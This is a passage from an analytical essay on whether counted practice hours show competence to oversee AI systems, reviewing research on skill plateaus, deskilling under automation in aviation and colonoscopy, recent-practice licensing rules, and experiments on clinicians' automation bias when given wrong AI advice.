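The dispute over definitions matters much less for a licensing authority than for theories of talent. Most logged hours are naïve practice by Ericsson's standard, and many would not meet Macnamara's looser one, which still required structured activities meant to improve performance. Even the most generous figure, 61%, applies to a kind of practice that a typical logbook does not record.

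### Why the results differ

Time on a task builds skill quickly at first, and then the gains level off. Ajmi and Aase describe a large study of complications after childbirth, in which the rate fell by 0.21% a year in a physician's first decade, 0.11% a year in the second and 0.05% a year in the third. If those yearly gains can be added together, more than half of the thirty-year improvement came in the first ten years. In another study, of 829 emergency cases that ended badly, physicians with at least a year and a half of experience were about a third less likely to have made a reasoning error.

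A study that compares people with ten and twenty years' experience will therefore miss most of the learning, which happens among beginners. McDaniel and colleagues (1988) found that experience predicted job performance best in groups with little experience on average, and in jobs that made low cognitive demands. Van Iddekinge and colleagues likewise found that earlier experience was somewhat more predictive when people had just started a new job, although this finding rests on few studies. The plateau supports a modest minimum for novices, but it gives much less support to a high threshold that separates the moderately experienced from the very experienced.

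Researchers also measure experience in different ways. *Work Experience and Job Performance* (Econlib, 2013) reports that Quinones and colleagues distinguish measures of time, such as years in a job, from measures of amount, such as how often someone has done a task. A study of 356 heart specialists and 145,247 procedures found lower patient mortality for specialists who had treated more patients, but no such link with years since medical school. In a study of chest surgeons, however, those over 45 had lower patient mortality whatever their caseload. The number of repetitions is probably the better measure for many tasks, but it is not always reliable.

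*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists several changes that come with years of work and that researchers can seldom separate. Physicians treat more patients and sometimes specialise, but they also grow older, move further from their training and see standards change. If average performance stays flat as years increase, ageing or outdated knowledge could be cancelling out real learning.

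The measured link between practice and performance also depends on how researchers record each. In the 2014 meta-analysis, practice explained 20% of the variance in performance when people recalled their practice in interviews, but only 5% when they or a computer logged it as it happened. Successful people may remember practising more than they did, though the studies with logs may also have differed in other ways. Practice explained 26% of the variance when researchers measured performance by membership in a group, such as professionals, and 8% when they used an objective score.

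Finally, most of these studies compare different people, whereas premise 2 is about change within one person. Hambrick and colleagues point out that training could improve everyone even if those who trained most were no better than the rest, because some people start lower or learn more slowly. In one chess club, players needed from 3,016 to 23,608 hours to reach master level. Weak correlations therefore do not refute premise 2, but they make it hard to infer a person's competence from their total hours, as premise 5 requires an authority to do.

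### Judgement that no syllabus lists

The best argument for counting hours is that people learn things on the job that nobody could have written down for them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but questioning them about particular cases revealed a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Examiners could not have tested for those cues at the time because they didn't know them.

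Long experience may also matter most in high-risk cases, where an overall average can hide its effect. In a study of 66,933 emergency admissions described by Ajmi and Aase, having a physician with more than 20 years' experience was associated with a lower risk of death within 30 days, but only among high-risk patients. An authority concerned mainly with rare, severe cases could reasonably give that finding more weight than a weak overall correlation, though it comes from one observational study.

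Varied exposure can help even when each event is rare. Suppose ten kinds of fault each occur once in 10,000 hours. An operator with 1,500 hours has a 78% chance of having met at least one, but will on average have met only one or two of the ten. The operator could learn from those hours to stay calm and work through a surprise, but the hours are poor evidence that the operator can handle any particular fault.

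The hours that fit this argument have much in common with the nurses' hours. The cases vary, and some are difficult. The person commits to a judgement before learning the answer, and the answer arrives soon enough to connect with what the person saw. A radiologist who reads each scan before opening the AI system's report, and later sees the biopsy results, gains such hours. So does a safety driver who works in different weather and traffic and reviews recordings of each intervention with an engineer. A driver who repeats one quiet route, or a reviewer who approves drafts and never hears what happened to them, mostly learns what normal operation looks like.

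But once the researchers had identified the cues the nurses used, they built a training programme around them, so new nurses could study the early signs of infection instead of discovering them over years at the bedside. The first overseers of a new AI system may likewise need long experience to learn how it fails, but later overseers could learn much of this from a collection of its known mistakes.

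## How skill fades when a machine does the work

Premise 3 is that the competence a person gained from logged hours lasts until it is needed. A year at a desk shows up as a gap in a pilot's log, but a year of letting the autopilot do nearly all the flying adds to the total hours while some skills get hardly any practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

In the early 1980s, computers were taking over the control of industrial plants. Engineers kept people in the control room to watch the computers and step in when conditions became abnormal. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this arrangement removes the practice people need to step in.

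An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An expert who has spent years watching a computer do the work may therefore have become a beginner again. By the time the operator takes manual control, something has usually gone wrong already. If the plant then responds oddly, a rusty operator will struggle to tell whether the cause is the original fault or a clumsy correction.

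Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the result, which someone who only watches rarely does. Bainbridge reported a concern that the former manual operators who monitored the new plants were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. This makes it harder to set a threshold of hours. Suppose people with 2,000 hours on an automated system usually take over well, but all of them first did the work by hand for ten years. An authority could not assume that newcomers with 2,000 hours and no manual experience would do as well.

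Bainbridge distinguished fading skill from losing track of the situation. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over lacks that feel, however recently they have practised.

She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was impossible, giving them simulator practice. The most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Her paper is an argument supported by earlier research and does not measure how fast skill declines.

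### Recent practice against total hours

Airline pilots are a good group for testing the argument because they log their hours and a simulator can record exactly how they fly. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline who had between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial flying. Each flew an approach in cloud and a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director (a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make). The runway never came into view, so the pilot had to abandon the landing and climb away. In 2010, Ebbatson and three colleagues published an article on the relationship between recent flying and manual handling.

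Ebbatson found that pilots' total hours had no significant correlation with any measure of how they flew. But after allowing for total hours, pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily on the way down. The pilots had averaged three such approaches. The correlation between recent approaches and variation in airspeed was −0.436, so recent practice accounted for about 19% of the differences between pilots in airspeed variation. Hours spent on older, less automated airliners were related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately the aircraft flew.

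The contrast between recent and long-term practice is less sharp than it looks. Ebbatson calculated dozens of correlations, some of which would look significant by chance. He also seems to have used a more lenient test for recent practice, since a correlation of −0.381 for recent practice has a p-value of 0.005, while one of −0.380 for career hand-flying has a p-value of 0.010. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real link.) Under the stricter test, only five of the twelve significant correlations with recent practice would remain significant, compared with six for career hand-flying. The link between recent practice and airspeed would be one of the five. This matters because Ebbatson notes that poor speed control contributes to many accidents blamed on manual flying.

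Pilots also have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot. Those who fly well by hand may do it more often, in which case skill would be causing the practice. A later study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), is less open to this objection because it compared pilots whose routes gave them very different numbers of landings. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the task and the pilots in more detail. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots had to fly the approach by hand in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet.

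| Group | Average total hours | Average hours on type | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 2,415 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 3,469 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 3,847 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 2,909 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and which group a pilot belonged to predicted accuracy better than anything else in the analysis. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total hours, hours on type or years since flight school. An authority that ranked the first officers by total hours or by hours on type would have put the long-haul group ahead.

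The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the larger A340, so the aircraft could explain part of the difference. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. Both simulator studies show that pilots with less recent practice fly less accurately, which is what fading skill would produce. However, neither study followed the same pilots over time, so they did not measure a decline in any pilot's skill.

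### Hand control and thinking

A pilot flying without automation has to control the aircraft by hand, know where it is, work out what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested these abilities separately in 16 working Boeing 747 pilots. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, almost twelve times the US minimum for an airline certificate. All had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised it, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None practised navigating without the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

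The pilots' hand control was mostly intact. While arriving at the airport with both aids off, they strayed from their assigned course once in 48 opportunities, from their altitude 5 times and from their speed 7 times. With the autopilot on, they strayed 0, 1 and 4 times, and the differences were not statistically significant. The main exception was when they abandoned the landing. Flying by hand with the flight director on, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 when it was off.

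Navigation was much worse. Without the computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without an error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next, although all but one could still tune the older radio equipment.

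The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. Twelve pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became wrong, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half the group triggered it at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instruments in training did no better than the rest.

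Casner's team tested each pilot only once, so some of these weaknesses could be long-standing. The team describes an earlier experiment that did measure forgetting. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand control held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills deteriorated significantly.

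The good results for hand control are consistent with the other two simulator studies. Casner and colleagues counted a speed or altitude error only when a pilot was off by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, while Ebbatson and Haslbeck measured smaller deviations. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within Casner's limits. Casner and colleagues also warn that their findings depend on pilots having mastered these skills at the start, and that the results could be different if pilots did less hand-flying in early training.

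Most of an overseer's work is closer to Casner's navigation and failure tasks than to moving a control column, so it probably relies on the skills that fade sooner. Attention may slow the loss. The researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Pilots who follow the computer's work may be rehearsing the navigation in their heads. But the correlation could also arise because some people lose track easily with or without a computer.

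### Endoscopists working without AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether routine use of such a tool changed how well doctors did when it was off, as measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

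Researchers studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

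This observational comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. All four centres adopted the tool, so there was no group without it for comparison, and detection might have dropped anyway because of changes in the patients or the season. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, colonoscopies were chosen at random for AI once the centres had it, which makes it less likely that doctors were saving the tool for patients with more to find.

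The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell most at centres where it had started highest, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. Some of that pattern would appear without any loss of skill, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to have a more ordinary three months next.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised thousands of times, and they were still performing colonoscopies. They may instead have got used to the tool and searched less carefully without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. If the Polish doctors carried that habit into unaided examinations,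 they could start searching carefully again soon after the tool was removed.

Pedersen's own trial, in Norway, is the most direct challenge to the Polish result. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before using AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six doctors who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six ended with a higher rate than they began with, and three with a lower one. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

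The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their trial does not rule out a smaller lasting effect, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. They also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady for three years after a hospital adopted AI, but ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

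There is little evidence on people who train with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better results in later colonoscopies for doctors who had trained with AI than for those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that AI helps trainees while they use it and identified its effect on their later unaided work as the priority for research.

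Whichever explanation of the Polish result is correct, the doctors' logs would not have shown the change. A doctor who had logged 2,000 colonoscopies by December would have logged more by March, even if they were finding fewer adenomas without AI by then.

### Rules that count recent practice

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power do not rely on premise 3. They set recent-practice requirements, under which licence holders must have done the task a certain number of times, or for certain hours, within a recent period. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises two US examples.

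A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Every licensed operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

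The reactor rule requires 56 or 60 hours a quarter, which keeps operators familiar with the control room, its procedures and the current state of the plant but does little to prepare them for emergencies. If an emergency occurred once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier hypothetical, an operator who worked the minimum of 224 hours a year would have about a 2% chance of facing one each year. The simulator exercises and the annual test are meant to cover situations that rarely arise on ordinary shifts.

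Counting by calendar quarter also permits long gaps. An operator could work the first seven days of January and the last seven days of June, satisfy the rule in both quarters, and go 167 days in between without a shift. That is longer than the four months after which Mengelkoch's pilots had lost much of their mental skill. The airline rule counts back 90 days from the current date, so it does not allow such a long gap.

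The 40 supervised hours let a returning operator relearn the job beside someone who can correct mistakes. But the requirement is 40 hours whether the operator missed the minimum by one shift or has been away for a year.

The US minimum of three landings in 90 days gives a pilot recent practice in the most delicate phases of flight, in the right type of aircraft. But the count doesn't show how long the pilot flew by hand before touching down, and the FAA was not collecting that figure for airlines either. It also leaves out the mental tasks that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble. Three landings may also be too few to preserve precise control. At their average rates, the two long-haul groups in *Flying the Needles* would make about 7 and 10 landings in 90 days, at least twice the minimum, yet they flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots.

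The airline rule still has some use, because a pilot can be less precise than a colleague and still meet the minimum standard for a licence. All of Ebbatson's pilots had just passed their annual licence check when he tested them. An examiner judged 22% of them weak but tolerable on the harder task. The licence check had excluded unsafe pilots, but an authority that wanted to know who could cope with an engine failure and no automation would have needed the harder task too.

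Regulators sometimes set different intervals for different skills. Casner and colleagues note that US private pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which demands more thought. The shorter limit for the more mentally demanding skill fits what researchers know about forgetting. The weak point is again what counts as practice, since an approach on autopilot apparently satisfies the instrument rule.

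A recent-practice rule for overseers would have the same problem. A radiologist who reviews AI-drafted reports every day would easily meet a minimum number of shifts without reading any scans unaided. To preserve unaided performance, the rule would have to count cases that the radiologist judged before seeing the AI's answer.

### Better checkers and weaker reserves

Employers also influence how much unaided practice people get, and they have less reason to pay for it as the automation improves. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of that decision. In it, an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The staff can draw on simple evidence that anyone could use, their own specialist skill, and the checker, and the model adds these sources together:

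d′² = simple evidence + human skill + checker

Here d′, the sensitivity index, measures how well the staff and the checker together tell errors from correct items. If they wrongly flag 5% of correct items, the share of errors they detect is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. When the checker fails, the checker's term drops to zero.

Evidence has diminishing returns in this formula. Suppose the simple evidence is worth 0.25 and the staff's skill 0.48. With a weak checker worth 2.25, one more unit of skill would raise detection from about 53% to 64%. With a strong checker worth 16, it would add only 0.2 percentage points, because the checker already catches nearly everything. The organisation decides whether to pay for skill while the strong checker is working, which is when more skill adds least. If the checker then failed, the same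 unit of skill would raise detection from 21% to 37%.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each weighs the cost of practice and training against the expected harm from missed errors. The results below describe the organisations after a long period in which the checker worked.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors detected, checker working | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods later |
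|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors on a normal day and 21.5% on the day the checker fails. Its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors, but they still let skill fade because failures are rare enough to make this worthwhile. Averaged over a long history, this organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During failures alone, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. Managers who bear only part of the harm keep even less skill.

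These figures come from invented parameters, and no one has measured such a decline in a real organisation. The model also assumes that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, so a better tool could give the organisation a reason to invest in skill. Training could also replace the practice that routine work no longer provides. The model does show that an organisation can get good results with the checker on and very poor results without it, even if no one has been negligent. The staff of all three organisations could log the same number of reviewing hours.

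A regulator could require a minimum level of unaided detection. In one version of the simulation, organisations start with equal skill and must be able to detect half of the errors without the checker. This requirement adds nothing to an organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Staff can also flag more items during a failure. If they accept false alarms on 20% of correct items instead of 5%, detection in the worst case rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, but they have much more rechecking to do.

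### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill it would need in the meantime. Let the required level be 1, and suppose that staff lose 10% of their skill in each period and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that starts at exactly 1 meets the requirement on the first day, then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at or above 1 throughout, it must start at

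1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The exponent is three because the skill declines three times between the first decision and the fourth. The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took twelve periods, the organisation would have to start at about 3.19. It could hold a smaller reserve if new staff were already in training, if checking by hand during the failure kept people in practice, or if it could safely suspend the work until the checker returned.

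The same arithmetic applies to a certificate with an expiry date. Suppose a certificate lasts twelve months, and an overseer who gets no unaided practice loses 2% of their remaining skill each month. To be at the required level on the last day, the overseer would have to start at about 1.27 times that level. If an authority set the pass mark at exactly the required level, some of the people it certified would fall below that level within weeks. The authority could raise the pass mark, test more often or require practice between tests, but it would have to measure the rate of loss to know how much was enough.

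## Whether experienced people catch an AI system's errors

Premise 4 is that the competence people gained in their logged hours is the competence needed to operate or oversee an AI system. Suppose a hospital wants someone to check the output of an AI tool that reads chest X-rays, and three people apply. Anna has experience in the underlying work, having read X-rays for twenty years, always without the tool. Ben has experience with the system, having used it every day in the two years since he qualified. Carla has experience in finding the system's errors. She has used it for only six months, but she spent them going through its mistakes with a specialist who knew what each patient turned out to have.

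A rule based on total time would favour Anna, and one based on time on type would favour Ben. Neither would pick out Carla, because a count of hours does not record which outputs were wrong or whether the person noticed.

To correct a wrong output, an overseer must be able to judge the case correctly, must form that judgement instead of adopting the tool's, and must keep to it when the tool's output differs. Anna's twenty years surely help her judge X-rays, but they may or may not help her meet the other two requirements. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving wrong advice to people with different amounts of experience.

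### When the advice is wrong

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

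Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced readers' accuracy still fell by almost half when the suggestions were wrong. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that this was surprising. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so some of the drop could be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder. The groups were also small, averaging nine people each (27 people in three groups).

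Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested a larger group of 259 Swedish primary-care physicians and medical students. Participants classified 21 photographs of eardrums as showing an acute infection, fluid without an acute infection, or a normal ear. They then judged the same photographs again in a new order, this time with probabilities from a fictitious AI system. The system favoured the wrong diagnosis for three photographs, and the table covers only those three.

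| Clinical experience | People | Right without advice | Right after wrong advice | Right answers that people abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% | 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | 52% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | 47% |

The last column is derived from the study's index of automation bias, which divides the number of right answers that people abandoned after seeing wrong advice by the number they kept. Across all participants, people abandoned 174 right answers and kept 148, for an index of 1.2. The most experienced physicians had an index of 0.9, which means they gave up about 47% of their right answers. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that wrong advice had not misled these physicians.

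The most experienced physicians finished 19 points ahead of the students, but they had been 21 points ahead before anyone saw the advice. Most of their advantage therefore came from being better at the diagnosis, and little from being harder to mislead. The comparison is based on 102 judgements, from 34 physicians who each assessed three photographs. Those photographs were also harder than the others. Before the advice, 41% of answers on them were right, compared with 67% on the rest, and people may follow advice more readily when they are unsure.

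Specialised experience may protect people from an AI system's errors better than years of general practice, which could include little of the relevant work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. The radiologists read each scan with and without a commercial AI tool, which had falsely marked a harmless vessel on half of the scans. The three trainees were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 with it. Among the fully qualified radiologists, the count fell from 18 to 14 for the three generalists and stayed at 19 for the three neuroradiologists, who specialise in brain scans.

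Three people are too few to show that neuroradiologists are immune. In addition, all the errors were false alarms, which the tool marks on the screen for an expert to inspect. An overseer gets no such prompt when the tool misses an aneurysm. Many readers in Kim's study worried little about misses because they trusted that the makers had tuned the software to catch as much as possible.

Comparisons between trainees and qualified staff give similar results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. When the AI system's diagnosis was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. Students also changed their minds more often. However, each person saw only three examinations, and the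 difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. The system was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, so the results are weak evidence of how people treat a tool that is nearly always right.

The study with the widest gap between more and less experienced people also has the least data. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to decide from written records whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. An AI tool highlighted relevant behaviour in some of the records and suggested a diagnosis. When its suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had not finished their medical training made the right decision none of four times (0%), and those who had finished did so four of six times (67%). Six of these ten decisions concerned the same child, whose notes still contained a sentence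 giving the diagnosis, which the researchers had failed to remove.

In a simulated intensive-care ward, experience made little measurable difference to whether physicians caught an AI system's errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 physicians six simulated patients each. The physicians set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses recommended by an AI, which were dangerously high or low for two of the six patients. Physicians with less than five years in intensive care said they would stop 79% of the unsafe recommendations, compared with 83% for those with five years or more, a difference that could easily be chance. The errors were deliberately extreme, and subtler ones might have shown a larger difference between the groups.

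The junior physicians in that experiment asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, and the senior ones in 28%. If asking for help counts as catching the error, the juniors caught 94% of the unsafe recommendations and the seniors 91%. This assumes the colleague would have rejected the dose, which seems likely for doses this extreme. A junior overseer with a senior colleague on call may therefore be as safe as a senior one working alone, and a certificate based only on the individual's hours would not reflect this. However, the juniors were easier to persuade. Only two physicians gave in when the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, and both were junior.

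In all six experiments, the more experienced people did at least slightly better when given wrong advice, so experience in the underlying work probably helps somewhat. How much it helps is unclear, because the difference was large for mammograms but barely visible in intensive care, and most of the groups were small. Only Kim's three neuroradiologists resisted the wrong advice completely, so an authority has little reason to assume that long experience is enough.

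### Gaining from AI is different from resisting its errors

Before most of these results appeared, the largest study of experience and AI assistance suggested that experience hardly mattered. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. They measured each estimate's distance from the truth on a scale of 0 to 100. AI moved the half of the radiologists who gained most an average of 0.47 points closer to the truth, and moved the other half 0.36 points further away.

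Yu and colleagues then found that years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would gain. When the researchers combined the three factors, the radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09. Even how well the radiologists read X-rays without AI predicted their gains poorly.

Those results do not contradict the experiments with wrong advice, because Yu and colleagues asked who gained overall, across cases in which the AI was accurate and cases in which it was not. They did find that large AI errors made radiologists less accurate. But they did not test whether experienced radiologists were better at catching those errors, and a person's overall accuracy with a tool can hide the answer. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, then:

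accuracy with the tool = *a* × accuracy when it is right + (1 − *a*) × accuracy when it is wrong

Suppose the tool is right in 95% of cases. A deferential reader gets 98% of cases right when the tool is right and 20% when it is wrong, or 94.1% overall. A sceptical reader gets 93% right when the tool is right, because some of the scepticism is misplaced, and 80% when it is wrong, or 92.4% overall. The deferential reader has the better average, but the sceptical reader catches four times as many of the tool's errors. If all mistakes were equally harmful, a hospital might reasonably prefer the deferential reader for routine work, but that reader would be a poor choice for catching the tool's mistakes. The better the tool, the less the overall average depends on the cases it gets wrong, which are the cases for which the hospital needs an overseer.

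Unlike Yu's study, the later studies report the effects of right and wrong advice separately. In Hedman's study, right advice raised accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points in every group, so the experienced physicians gained about as much as the students. In Kim's study, the trainees found 69% of the real aneurysms without the tool and all of them with it, but the tool's false marks also misled them more than any other readers. An authority that looked only at the aneurysms they found would have considered them ideal users of the tool.

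Less experienced people often gain more from AI tools because they have more room to improve. In *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026) reviewed studies of AI tools that detect fractures and found the largest improvements among trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists. Yu and colleagues had found no such pattern, but everyone in their study was already a radiologist, so the range of experience was narrower and most of the early learning was over.

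Yu and colleagues also identified a statistical problem with certifying the people whom AI helps most. An unusual first score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which also complicated the Polish colonoscopy results. When the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker readers appeared to gain significantly more. The pattern disappeared when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

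Resisting wrong advice is not always a sign of skill either. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were malignant, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong in five cases. The dermatologists kept a correct answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 10% of the time. They resisted wrong advice largely because they rarely changed their answers, whatever the AI advised.

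Dermatologists with more years of practice trusted the system less, and so resisted wrong advice slightly more and used right advice slightly less. Each effect was about one percentage point per decade of experience. This looks more like a general reluctance to follow the AI than an ability to tell when it is wrong. On the measures used in the section on fading skill, such reluctance raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but does not necessarily improve the sensitivity index (d′).

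Leroy's study may show the same trade-off. When the AI suggestion was right, fully trained clinicians made the right decision in 9 of 16 cases and trainees in 11 of 16. These numbers are too small to show that fully trained clinicians ignore good advice.

Some people recognise the right answer and follow the AI anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study of trainees in breast imaging, scored their classification of each image separately from their decision about the patient's management. Where the AI estimate was wrong but the trainee had classified the image correctly, 19.4% still changed the patient's management to match the AI. A wrong classification with the right management occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

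Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel obliged to follow up a spot the software had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. More hours of reading scans would not remove that worry, but a hospital policy might if it protected radiologists who overrule the software and recorded their reasons.

### Whether time with the system helps

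After two years of using the X-ray tool, Ben could have learned which images it tends to get wrong, or he could have stopped looking closely because it is usually right. Studies of clinicians provide little evidence about which is more likely. In Yu's study, earlier use of AI tools did not predict who gained from AI assistance. In Festor's, previous experience with AI had no detectable effect, but that experience was with AI research, only about eight of the 38 physicians had it, and none of them had used the simulated system before.

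People adjust their trust in a system to the performance they see. In Rainey's study, students rated their trust in AI at 4.1 out of 5 before they began and 3.4 at the end, and qualified radiographers' ratings fell from 3.9 to 3.2. Each had seen only three examinations and nobody had told them the right answers, but the system was poor enough for them to notice. A good system would presumably raise trust, and people who seldom hear about the errors they missed could come to trust it too much.

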